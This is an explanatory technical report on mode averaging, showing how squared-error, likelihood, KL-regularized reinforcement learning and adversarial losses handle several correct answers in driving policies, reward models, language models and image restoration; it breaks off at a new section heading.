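# Mode averaging in behavior cloning, reward learning and generative models

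## What mode averaging is

Mode averaging is an error a machine-learning model can make when its training data contain several distinct good answers to the same question but the model can give only one. It outputs a blend of them, which may be a bad answer.

If half of the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), a network trained to match the recordings as closely as possible on average will steer straight ahead (0) and hit the obstacle, which no recorded driver did. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes the same failure with a racecar. The learner in that example can express only a bell curve of fixed width over the possible actions, so it centers the curve between left and right and drives into the obstacle.

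Later sections reuse this setup as the *steering example* and add one detail. Drivers do not all turn by exactly the same amount, so the recorded angles scatter around −1 and around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scatter follows a bell curve, only about three recordings in ten million fall between −0.5 and +0.5.

### The basic terms

A *training loss* is a number that measures how badly a model's outputs miss the recorded answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes training as tuning the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to make the loss as small as possible. In the book's opening example, a network labels photographs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat, and each photograph has one right answer. In the steering example, the same view of the road is paired with −1 in some recordings and +1 in others, so a single output is compared with both. A common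 loss squares each error and takes the average. Steering straight then gives a loss of about 1, while turning right gives about 2 (almost 0 for half the drivers and 4 for the other half), so training favors steering straight, which causes the crash.

The *conditional distribution* is the set of answers that occur for a given input and how often each occurs. For the view of the obstacle, it has two narrow humps with almost nothing between them. Its average, 0, is the *conditional mean*. Each hump is a *mode*. Here the word means the whole cluster of answers, although statistics textbooks often use it only for the single most probable value. For example, the mode "pass on the left" includes slightly wide and slightly tight left turns.

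A *multimodal target* is a conditional distribution of correct outputs with two or more separated modes. ("Multimodal" here does not refer to mixing text, images and sound.) *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for robot actions. For each observation, a finite number of sets must contain every action the expert might take, and the smallest distance between any two sets must be greater than zero. The target is multimodal when there are two or more sets rather than the usual one. The tails of a bell curve never end, so the steering example meets this definition only after they are cut off. Cutting each curve off at three spreads from its center leaves a left set from −1.3 to −0.7 and a right set from 0.7 to 1.3, with a gap of 1.4 between them.

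The variance of the steering angles is 1.01. Of this, 0.01 is scatter within each mode and 1.00 is *between-mode variance*, which exists only because the two modes have different means. So the drivers differ almost entirely in which side they take.

Datres and colleagues attribute multimodal targets to differing styles among experts, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observation. Their standard example is a robot arm that must move its hand to a given point. Several separate joint settings can put the hand there, but the average of two of them may put it somewhere else. Ke and colleagues also cite differences in skill and clumsy interfaces between the human demonstrator and the robot.

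*Hidden context* is anything that affects a person's judgment or action but that the model never receives as input. The term comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), where one example is the family income of students who rate a college-advice chatbot. A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable inside the model, and it can select which mode the model produces. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes an ordinary policy as a = π(o), where the action a depends only on the observation o, and a policy with a latent variable as a = π(o, z). In the steering example, z could be a coin flip, with heads for left and tails for right. This lets the model produce −1 on one occasion and +1 on another from the same view of the road, and the coin flip need not correspond to anything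 in the drivers' minds.

Three kinds of learning system recur throughout.

*Behavior cloning* learns a policy from demonstrations, which are records of what someone saw and what they did. A policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. The demonstrations replace a written goal or reward.

A *reward model* takes a situation and a candidate response and outputs a single score. For chatbots, the input is a prompt and a completion, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers usually fit the model to pairs of completions in which a person preferred one to the other. Later training pushes the chatbot toward responses that score highly.

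A *generative model* learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, and produces new ones that resemble them. It usually starts from random noise, so two runs produce different pictures. Many also accept a prompt or an earlier frame of video.

### Averaging, collapse and interpolation

Imagine a thousand drives past the obstacle with a trained policy at the wheel.

Under *mode averaging*, the model steers toward the middle. If it returns a single angle, that angle is 0, and all thousand cars head for the middle. If it returns a distribution, the distribution centers on 0. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the steering data by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the recorded angles most probable, is centered on 0 with a spread of about 1. Some cars will pass safely on one side or the other, but about 38% of the angles drawn from this curve lie between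 −0.5 and +0.5, where the drivers almost never steered. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this with a toy case of a single bell curve laid over a two-humped target and calls the result "mode-averaging", the sense used here.

Under *mode collapse*, all thousand cars pass on the right. Each drive is good, but the left-hand route is missing. The term is most familiar from generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators in which one network produces images while a second classifies them as real or fake. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes a collapsed generator as one that produces samples from only a few modes and misses many others found throughout the training data. In the worst case, it produces the same sample every time.

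Under *mode interpolation*, most cars pass on the left or the right, in roughly equal numbers, but occasionally one steers 0.2, between the two. Aithal, Maini and colleagues introduced the term in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They trained one on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centered at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples landed in the gaps between neighboring curves, where there was no training data. Another model, which they trained on photographs of hands, produced some hands with extra fingers.

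Interpolation and averaging both put outputs where the data have none, but the experiments of Aithal and colleagues suggest that they are different faults. Interpolated samples became rarer as the training set grew, and those between the second and third curves became much rarer when the third curve moved from 3 to 4. Neither more data nor wider separation reduces averaging. A million more demonstrations would only fix the network's answer more firmly at 0, and if the drivers had swerved to −10 and +10, the conditional mean would still be 0.

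The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "mode collapse", so readers need to check what each author means. *PacGAN* (2017) notes that the GAN literature had no agreed formal definition of mode collapse, and offers a working one, in which the generator puts much too little probability around some subset of the modes. Lei and colleagues use the phrase for robot policies that output "average" actions, which this report calls mode averaging. They contrast it with "mode bouncing", in which a policy picks left at one moment and right at the next. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) uses "mode collapse" for a loss of variety within modes. In the car example, cars would still pass on both sides, but the left turns would all be too similar. That paper also discusses "model collapse", the deterioration that occurs when developers train new models on the outputs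 of old ones.

Ke and colleagues describe policies that "interpolate" between modes and objectives that are "mode-covering", and in their driving example both lead to averaging. They recommend a "mode-collapsing" objective for such tasks, because a learner that always turns left, or always turns right, gets past the obstacle. GAN researchers treat mode collapse as a defect, but it can be the safe outcome in driving. Whether averaging or collapse is worse depends on whether the user needs variety or only one answer that works.

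### What the cases share, and where they part

Averaged steering, blurred pictures and reward models fitted to people who disagree share a structure. In each case, there are several good answers, the input lacks a variable that would tell them apart, and either the training objective or the model class permits only one answer.

Much of the error comes from a missing variable, the side each driver meant to take. Suppose the recordings included it and the network received it along with the view of the road. Each input would then have a single mode, and the best achievable average squared miss would fall from 1.01 to 0.01. Lei and colleagues prove that, in general, knowing the mode lowers the minimum squared error by exactly the between-mode variance. This result assumes the model is given the correct mode, but a car on the road must choose a side for itself. If it makes a perfect right turn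 where the recorded driver went left, the squared miss is 4, which is larger than the squared miss for the crash.

The last ingredient is a model that cannot represent the separate modes, which is easy to overlook because the data look like the cause. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), a paper on imitating diverse skills, states that maximum likelihood makes a model average over modes "that it cannot represent". If the model has two bell curves to place instead of one, with the same data and objective, the best fit puts one on each side of the obstacle. Keeping the single curve and changing the objective to penalize improbable outputs also prevents averaging, but the model then covers only one side. Deleting every left-turning driver from the data works too, but Datres and colleagues point out that a robot arm may need the discarded alternative when something blocks the other.

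The cases differ in what gets averaged. With actions and images, the model averages the outputs themselves. A steering angle is a number, and the network returns the mean of the angles in its training examples. An image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and the same arithmetic applies to each. The average of a picture of a ball on the left and a picture of the same ball on the right shows two faint balls. In both cases, the model produces an output that was not among the examples.

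A reward model scores responses rather than producing them, and it must give each response a single score for all users, even when the people who supplied the data disagree. Suppose passengers compare passing an obstacle on the left, passing it on the right, and driving straight into it. Half prefer left, half prefer right, and all rank the crash last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons ranks options by how often they win against the others, much as a voting rule would. Left and right each beat the other half the time and always beat the crash, so they tie for first and the crash comes last. The reward model therefore doesn't favor the crash, although the same split between left and right sends a cloned policy into the obstacle.

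Reward models fail in other ways. They may favor the majority's choice even when the outvoted minority had far more at stake. Or they may learn a *compromise reward*, which ranks highest an option that everyone finds tolerable but that is nobody's first choice. Even then, the scores are not ordinary averages. If people gave each response a numerical rating and the model fitted those ratings by least squares, it would return the mean rating, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons do not in general contain enough information to recover even the order of those means. So "averaging" is literal arithmetic on outputs for actions and images, but for rewards it is shorthand for combining many people's judgments into one score.

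## What each training loss does with several right answers

A network that steers into the obstacle can still achieve the lowest possible training loss. This depends on how the loss penalizes errors and which outputs the model can represent.

### Squared error and the mean

Write Y for the recorded steering angle, μ for its average, and a for the single angle the network returns. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

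E[(a − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (a − μ)²

Writing a − Y as (a − μ) + (μ − Y) and squaring it gives a cross term that averages to zero, because μ − Y does. The expected squared error is therefore (a − μ)² + Var(Y). The network can't change Var(Y), the variance of the recorded angles, so it minimizes the error by setting a = μ.

In the steering example, where μ is 0, the rough losses of 1 and 2 from the previous section are more precisely 1.01 for steering straight and 2.01 for choosing either side. Even a network that began training at +1, one of the correct answers, would move to 0, because the slope of the loss at a is 2(a − μ).

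When the network also receives inputs, the same thing happens separately for each view of the road. Miller, Goodman and Smyth state in *On loss functions which minimize to conditional expected values and posterior probabilities* that minimizing mean squared error is equivalent to minimizing the squared distance to the expected output for each input. Replacing every recorded angle with the average for its view before training would therefore not change which network is best.

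Other losses besides squared error also make the mean the best forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) reviews a theorem by Leonard Savage that identifies all of them, given some smoothness conditions. A loss has the mean as its best forecast for every distribution exactly when it can be written as φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where y is the outcome, x is the forecast and φ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Choosing φ(x) = x⁴ gives a loss that weighs large misses quite differently, but the best single steering angle is still 0.

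### Absolute error and the median

Suppose the loss is the distance |a − Y|. Moving a slightly to the right increases its distance from every recording on the left by the size of the step, and decreases its distance from every recording on the right by the same amount. The slope of the expected loss is therefore P(Y < a) − P(Y > a), the share of recordings to the left minus the share to the right. It depends only on how many recordings lie on each side, not on how far away they are. The slope is zero when the two shares are equal, and a is then a median.

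If 60% of drivers go right and 40% go left, the mean angle is 0.2, which still causes a crash. The median must have half the recordings on each side. Left turns supply only 40%, so the median also has to lie above the gentlest sixth of the right turns, at about 0.90, well inside the right-hand mode. The expected absolute error there is about 0.83, compared with 0.96 at an angle of 0.2. Minimizing absolute error can therefore produce a turn to one side where minimizing squared error averages the two, although that turn is shallower than most of the recorded right turns.

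This breaks down at 50/50. With each curve cut off at three spreads from its center, as in the previous section, every angle from −0.7 to 0.7 is a median with an expected absolute error of exactly 1. A right turn of 1 does slightly worse, at about 1.04. The loss doesn't favor angles that avoid the obstacle, so the result depends on where training started and on random variation in the sample. The median would jump to about 0.7 if 501 of 1,000 drivers went right, and to about −0.7 if 501 went left. A network whose output changes continuously with its input also has to pass through 0 somewhere between views where most drivers go left and views where most go right.

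Actions with several parts cause more trouble, because absolute error usually applies to each part separately. Suppose an action consists of a steering angle and a change of speed. A third of drivers swerve left at steady speed (−1, 0), a third swerve right while accelerating (+1, +1), and a third brake hard without steering (0, −1). The median steering angle and median change of speed are both 0, which sends the car straight at the obstacle without slowing down, although every driver did something sensible. Using straight-line distance between whole actions also fails, because the point with the smallest average distance to the three clusters is roughly (−0.21, −0.21), a slight left turn with slight braking.

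Gneiting argues that we can't say which of the two losses is right until someone specifies what the forecast is for. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who knew the process and always predicted the true conditional mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, while one who predicted 0.05 every day had an error of 0.96. The prices were so skewed that the fixed low guess did better under absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median.

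A loss that targets the mode directly is easy to define but hard to train with. Suppose the loss is 1 if the answer misses the recorded angle by more than 0.3, and 0 otherwise. Steering straight then has an expected loss of almost exactly 1, and either proper turn has about 0.5. But on any one recording, the loss changes only where the error crosses 0.3, so a small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the loss the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce it.

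### The part of the loss no network can remove

The previous section divided the steering variance of 1.01 into 0.01 within modes and 1.00 between them. The general rule is the *law of total variance*. If M is the mode a recording belongs to, then for any given input

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average scatter within modes, and the second is the between-mode variance. If two modes are a distance d apart and a share p of the recordings belongs to one of them, the second term equals p(1 − p)d², so doubling the distance quadruples it. With d = 2, it is 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 for the even split and 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 for the 60/40 split.

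Squared error can't fall below the whole sum. The lowest achievable expected loss is called the *Bayes loss*, and Meila (2022), in *Prediction Concepts*, stresses that it depends on the problem and the chosen loss, not on the model class or learning algorithm. Telling written English from written Japanese has a Bayes loss of about zero. Predicting a single steering angle from the view of the road has a Bayes loss of 1.01, and making the network a thousand times larger doesn't change it.

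An engineer can't tell what causes the floor from its size. A single broad hump of steering angles with variance 1.01 would produce the same training curve, but 0 would then be an ordinary angle. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to look at the recorded answers or fit a model that can represent separate modes.

A low squared error is also a poor guide to whether a policy is any good. Imagine a policy that picks left or right at random, in the same proportions and with the same scatter as the drivers. It never crashes more often than they do. Yet its expected squared distance from a randomly chosen recording is twice the variance, or 2.02, the worst score of the three:

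| Policy | Expected squared error | Gets past the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer 0 | 1.01 | No |
| Always steer +1 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Copy the drivers' full distribution | 2.02 | Yes |

This limits what a lower bound on squared error can show. Lei and colleagues use their result about knowing the mode to argue that a policy which chooses a mode first has a lower error floor than a one-stage generative policy. Their proof represents the one-stage policy by the average of its samples, but a robot executes only one sample, and the average of many good samples may be an action the policy would never take.

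### Likelihood and the two directions of KL divergence

A model that returns a probability distribution instead of one angle is usually trained by maximum likelihood. If the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is the squared error divided by a constant, plus another constant. Minimizing it therefore centers the curve on the mean, just as minimizing squared error does. *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) notes this for robot policies.

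Fitting the width of the bell curve as well as its center doesn't move the center. *Minimising the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2005) proves that the best fit from an exponential family, a large class of distributions, reproduces certain averages of the data. For a bell curve these are the average value and the average square, so the fit to the steering data has mean 0 and variance 1.01. About 71% of its samples lie more than 0.3 from the center of the nearest mode, compared with 0.3% of the drivers' turns. About 51% of the samples fall in the gap between the modes, and the other 20% are turns sharper than almost any driver made.

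The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. Let p be the distribution of the data and q the model. The *forward* KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(y) − log q(y)]

where E_p means an average over answers drawn from the data. The term with log p doesn't depend on the model. What remains is the average negative log-likelihood, so maximizing likelihood and minimizing forward KL are the same task. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) writes the standard objective of behavior cloning in exactly this form. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

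The *reverse* KL divergence swaps the roles and averages over the model's own answers:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)]

Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, but they penalize different mistakes. Forward KL is large when the data contain answers that the model considers very improbable. Reverse KL is large when the model produces answers that are very improbable in the data. Two candidate curves for the steering data show how much this matters (figures in nats):

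| Single bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| Narrow: mean +1, variance 0.01 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The broad curve has a far lower forward KL than the narrow one, because the narrow curve assigns almost no probability to what half the drivers do. The narrow curve has the lower reverse KL. Its value of 0.69 is the logarithm of 2, because the data have half the narrow curve's density wherever that curve has appreciable mass, and the other half of the data is on the left. An equally narrow curve on the left has the same reverse KL, so the starting point determines which side the model ends up on.

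Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive". Other common labels are "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) calls the result of using forward KL "mode averaging" and reports that it can be dangerous and that researchers therefore often recommend reverse KL for imitation.

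Ke and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on a problem small enough to compute exactly. An expert picks action a or action b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner may adopt one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture M that picks a and b occasionally and c the rest of the time. Minimizing forward KL selects M, while minimizing reverse KL selects one of the pure policies. Forward KL favors M even if M picks a and b only 5% of the time each and c the other 90%. M's forward KL is then 2.3 nats, whereas always picking a has infinite forward KL because it gives b zero probability.

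Reverse KL is harder to estimate from demonstrations than forward KL, which helps explain why likelihood remains the default. Forward KL needs only the expert's recorded actions. Reverse KL requires log p(y), the log-probability that the expert would have taken the action the learner just tried, and demonstrations don't include it. Ke and colleagues estimate reverse KL with a second network, but they concede that a correct estimate may need exponentially many samples.

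### Why the model class matters as much as the loss

The results in the table above depend on the model using only one bell curve. With two curves, one for each side of the obstacle, both divergences can fall to nearly zero. A later section covers *mixture density networks*, which rely on this by outputting several weighted bell curves.

A *categorical* output also avoids averaging the answers. It splits the steering range into narrow bins, and the network assigns a probability to each. Maximum likelihood sets each bin's probability to the share of recordings that fall in it, so the bins near −1 and +1 get most of the probability and the bins near 0 get almost none.

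In a sense this model is still averaging. If each drive is recorded as a list of zeros with a 1 in the bin the driver used, the mean of those lists is the list of bin frequencies, which is the distribution the model should learn. Unlike a mean angle, these frequencies show how often drivers went to each side. The car crashes again if an engineer then reduces the distribution to its mean angle. Sampling a bin or taking the most probable one avoids this.

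In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fit a target with several modes by minimizing forward KL and reverse KL in turn. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL spread it across the modes and reverse KL settled it on one, as textbooks describe. When the model was categorical, both directions closely recovered the target. The labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe how a model fails when it can't match the target, and a flexible enough model need not fail in either way. Even a network trained with squared error can keep multiple modes if it predicts something other than the final answer, as diffusion models do (a later section explains how).

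### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Language models have categorical outputs, one probability for each possible next word or word fragment, so imitation training doesn't force them to blend. Many then go through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, known as the *reference* model. The quantity to maximize is

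E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training, R(y) is the reward of response y, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is a reverse KL divergence, and such training often reduces variety, so the "mode-seeking" label looks like a ready explanation. Replacing the penalty with forward KL looks like the cure.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the explanation doesn't carry over. (Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.) The penalty measures distance from the reference model, which is not the distribution that training aims at. The actual target, the policy that maximizes the whole expression, is

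G(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence to G. A flexible model trained perfectly would reproduce G, so the number of modes it keeps depends on how many G has. To find out, compare two responses:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

Suppose a reference driver goes left and right equally often, and the reward is 1.0 for right and 0.9 for left. The optimal policy goes right about 52% of the time at β = 1 and 73% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it goes left about once in 22,000 drives. At β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, right is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as left. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

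Equal rewards cause a different problem, because they preserve any imbalance the reference model had between correct answers. In mathematics training, for example, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, so the exponential factor is the same for all correct answers. If the reference model made one correct solution 15 times as likely as another, the optimal policy does too, at any β.

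When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response is favored. In one of the paper's simulations, a response with reward 0.75 was more probable under the reference model than a response with reward 1.0 (log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95). The formula predicts that the favored response switches at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

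A forward KL penalty leads to a different target, β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This target can also concentrate on a single answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that the total probability of all strategies except the best is at most β/Δ times their total probability under the reference model, where Δ is the reward gap between the best strategy and the runner-up. In the driving example at β = 0.001, that allows at most 0.5% of drives to go left, which is far more than under the reverse penalty but still not close to balanced.

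Some guarantees against mode collapse only show that no action's probability reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for training with a KL penalty, provided the reference model's probabilities are all above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But an action with probability 10⁻⁴³ satisfies the theorem, even though the model would almost never choose it.

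Other researchers still consider the choice of divergence decisive. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that reinforcement learning often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem in several attempts. They blame the field's focus on reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also blames reverse KL, and proposes an approximation to forward KL. Its forward KL is measured from the target distribution to the model, whereas the forward penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues analyze is measured from the reference model, so the two results are compatible.

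The model class may matter here too, even for large language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't reproduce its target exactly. Such a model can easily concentrate on one valid response, because it only has to make each successive word probable. To spread probability correctly over all valid responses, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the responses branch. The paper therefore makes a qualitative prediction that training with a small β drifts toward a few valid responses, even when the ideal target contains many.

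An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the training process itself, as well as the shape of the target, contributes to the loss of right answers. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favored. The formula explains a persistent preference for 1 but not any run that settled on 2, because when two answers are equally rewarded, the optimal policy still gives a higher probability to the one the original model favored.

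The remedy changes the rewards. Among the responses whose reward exceeds a chosen threshold, the method picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor. Every other response above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus β times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. This cancels the reference model's effect on their relative probabilities, so all responses above the threshold are equally probable in the target. On the integer task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 in nearly equal numbers. On creative questions put to another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 under a standard method to 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. By a separate measure, the answers in both cases differed less in meaning than the untrained model's.

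## Averaging in image, video and text generation

Suppose one row of a picture is dark on the left and light on the right, and the boundary is equally likely to be at any of five neighboring positions. Every possible picture has a sharp edge. A network trained with squared error returns the mean for each pixel separately. If dark is 0 and light is 1, that mean is the probability that the boundary lies to the pixel's left. Brightness therefore rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 across the uncertain stretch, which a viewer sees as blur.

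Absolute error instead gives the median of each pixel's possible values, which keeps this edge sharp and puts it at the middle position. But if the object is a thin bright line that could be at any of five pixels, each pixel is dark in four of the five possible pictures, so the median erases the line. Squared error leaves a smear at a fifth of the line's brightness.

Video prediction has this problem in every frame, because the earlier frames rarely determine what moves next. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error*, trained networks to predict the next frame from the previous four. They attribute the blur in such predictions to squared error, because predicting the mean minimizes it. The blur gets worse further into the future, as the possible continuations diverge.

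### How an adversarial loss penalizes the average

Imagine a clip X that continues as Y half the time and as Y′ the other half. Squared error leads the network to predict (Y + Y′)/2. Mathieu and colleagues added a second network, the *discriminator*, which receives X followed by some candidate frames and outputs the probability that those frames are real. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the predicting network (the *generator*) fixed. Give the discriminator a real continuation with the target 1 and a generated one with the target 0, and adjust it to tell them apart.
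2. Keep the discriminator fixed. Take a different clip and adjust the generator so that its frames score closer to 1.

The generator's loss in step 2 is the negative logarithm of its score. No real clip continues with the average of Y and Y′, so a good discriminator scores that average near 0 and the loss is very large. If the generator always produces Y instead, Y appears in half of the real clips and all of the generated ones, so the optimal discriminator gives it a score of 1/3, for a loss of about 1.1. Squared error measures the distance to the one future that was recorded, whereas the discriminator's score depends on whether the frames could plausibly follow the clip.

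A generator that always produces Y and never Y′ has undergone mode collapse. Mathieu and colleagues published results from a generator with no random input, so it could produce only one continuation per clip. They observed no difference when they added random noise.

Training was also unstable. With the adversarial loss alone, the generator can find frames that the discriminator classifies as real but that don't resemble the recorded future. The discriminator learns to reject them, the generator finds others, and the cycle repeats. Mathieu and colleagues therefore kept the squared error with a weight of 1 and gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.05, which moves predictions partly back toward the average.

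They scored the predictions by *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels (dB), where 3 dB more means half the squared error. In the moving parts of 378 test videos, the squared-error network scored 27.6 dB on the first predicted frame, below the 28.6 dB from repeating the last input frame. The adversarial version scored 30.6 dB and was slightly sharper (25.2 against 24.7 on their sharpness scale), but by the second frame the two were equally sharp. A network that fully minimized squared error should have had the best PSNR, so the squared-error network was probably far from its optimum. The adversarial network had also trained on larger image patches. For both reasons, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding averages.

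Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction*, measured the loss of variety directly, on videos of a robot arm moving at random. Human judges saw a real and a generated video and had to pick out the fake. A purely adversarial model fooled them most often, but its predictions for the same clip were much more alike than those of models trained with latent variables. When they combined the adversarial loss with latent variables (in a variational autoencoder, which a later section explains), the predictions became more varied but somewhat less realistic on the robot videos. An older model with visibly blurry output had the highest PSNR.

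In image restoration, which recovers a clean picture from a damaged one, diffusion models have since overtaken adversarial training. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) reports that diffusion methods tend to be both more accurate and more realistic, partly because adversarial networks are hard to optimize. The paper's own results on damaged photographs of faces are more mixed. It measures realism by the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values better. The adversarial method GFPGAN has an FID of 46.7 and a PSNR of 25.0. One diffusion method, BFRffusion, beats it on both, with an FID of 41.5 and a PSNR of 26.2. Another, DiffBIR, has a better PSNR (25.4) but a much worse FID (59.1).

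### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blurry models consistently score higher on PSNR for a mathematical reason. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) separates two goals of image restoration. *Distortion* is the average discrepancy between the restored image and the original. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of real images, whether or not each restored image resembles its own original. The paper connects perceptual quality to a real-or-fake test like the one Lee and colleagues used. If the two distributions match exactly, even the best possible judge is right only half the time.

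Restoration researchers call the conditional mean the *posterior mean*. To show how unrealistic it can look, Blau and Michaeli added noise to pure black-and-white images of handwritten digits and restored them. The posterior means were blurry.

Choosing the single most probable image doesn't solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli mixed blank images into a set of handwritten digits, so that about one image in eleven was blank. As the noise increased, the most probable restoration was more and more often a blank. The blanks are identical while the digits all differ slightly, so a blank is by far the most common single image even though most of the data are digits. Each restoration is then a real image, but as a group the restorations are badly unrepresentative of the data.

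Their main theorem covers every measure of distortion, including those designed to mimic human vision. Once a method is as good as possible, it can improve either distortion or perceptual quality only by worsening the other. The tradeoff is steepest at its extremes, so the last small reduction in distortion greatly lowers perceptual quality. In a test of 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, none achieved both the best perceptual quality and the lowest distortion on any of six distortion measures.

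*Posterior sampling* draws its answer at random from all the images that could have produced the damaged input, in proportion to their probability. The original and the sample are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared error is twice the minimum, as it was for the policy that copied the drivers' full distribution. Perfect perceptual quality therefore never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, which is a loss of 3 dB in PSNR.

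The cost is often lower. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the whole curve for squared error. They measure perceptual quality by the *Wasserstein-2 distance*, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move the restored images to turn their distribution into that of real images. Let D\* be the squared error of the posterior mean and P\* its Wasserstein-2 distance from real images. The lowest squared error possible at a distance of at most P is

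D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)² for P ≤ P\*

and D\* for any larger P.

For example, let the original be a single number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the observation add independent noise, also of variance 1. The posterior mean is half the observation, and D\* is 0.5. The restored numbers have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, so P\* is 0.29. The lowest mean squared error that still matches the true distribution exactly is 0.5 + 0.29² ≈ 0.59, reached by multiplying the observation by 0.71 instead of 0.5. Posterior sampling would give a mean squared error of 1.00.

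The steering example has no such saving for a single view of the road. The posterior mean is always 0, so D\* and the square of P\* are both 1.01, and a perfect match has the full error of 2.02. The noisy-number example has a saving because the observation carries partial information about the answer.

Freirich and colleagues prove that at every point between the two ends of the curve, a weighted average of the posterior mean and the best perfectly realistic restoration is optimal. For images, this means blending a blurry picture with a sharp one, pixel by pixel. The blend can be optimal because this kind of perceptual quality depends on the whole collection of outputs, so the output for a particular input need not be a plausible original.

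Ohayon and colleagues turned the theory into a method. A network trained with squared error predicts the blurry posterior mean, and a flow model, a relative of diffusion models, then moves that prediction step by step toward a sharp image. On the face benchmark, the method had the best FID (37.5) and PSNR (26.4) of the eleven methods compared.

That method is designed for the realistic end of the curve. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) presents a single model that can be moved along the curve by changing an extra input, the *lookahead*. At the lowest lookahead, the model approximates the posterior mean. Raising the lookahead moves the output toward the distribution of real images. On animal photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, raising it from lowest to highest reduced PSNR from 25.0 to 23.2 (about 50% more squared error) and improved FID from 13.5 to 9.1.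 The proof that intermediate settings are optimal covers only Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. When the missing pixels formed one solid box, the tradeoff was no longer smooth near the realistic end.

### What a sharp image can hide

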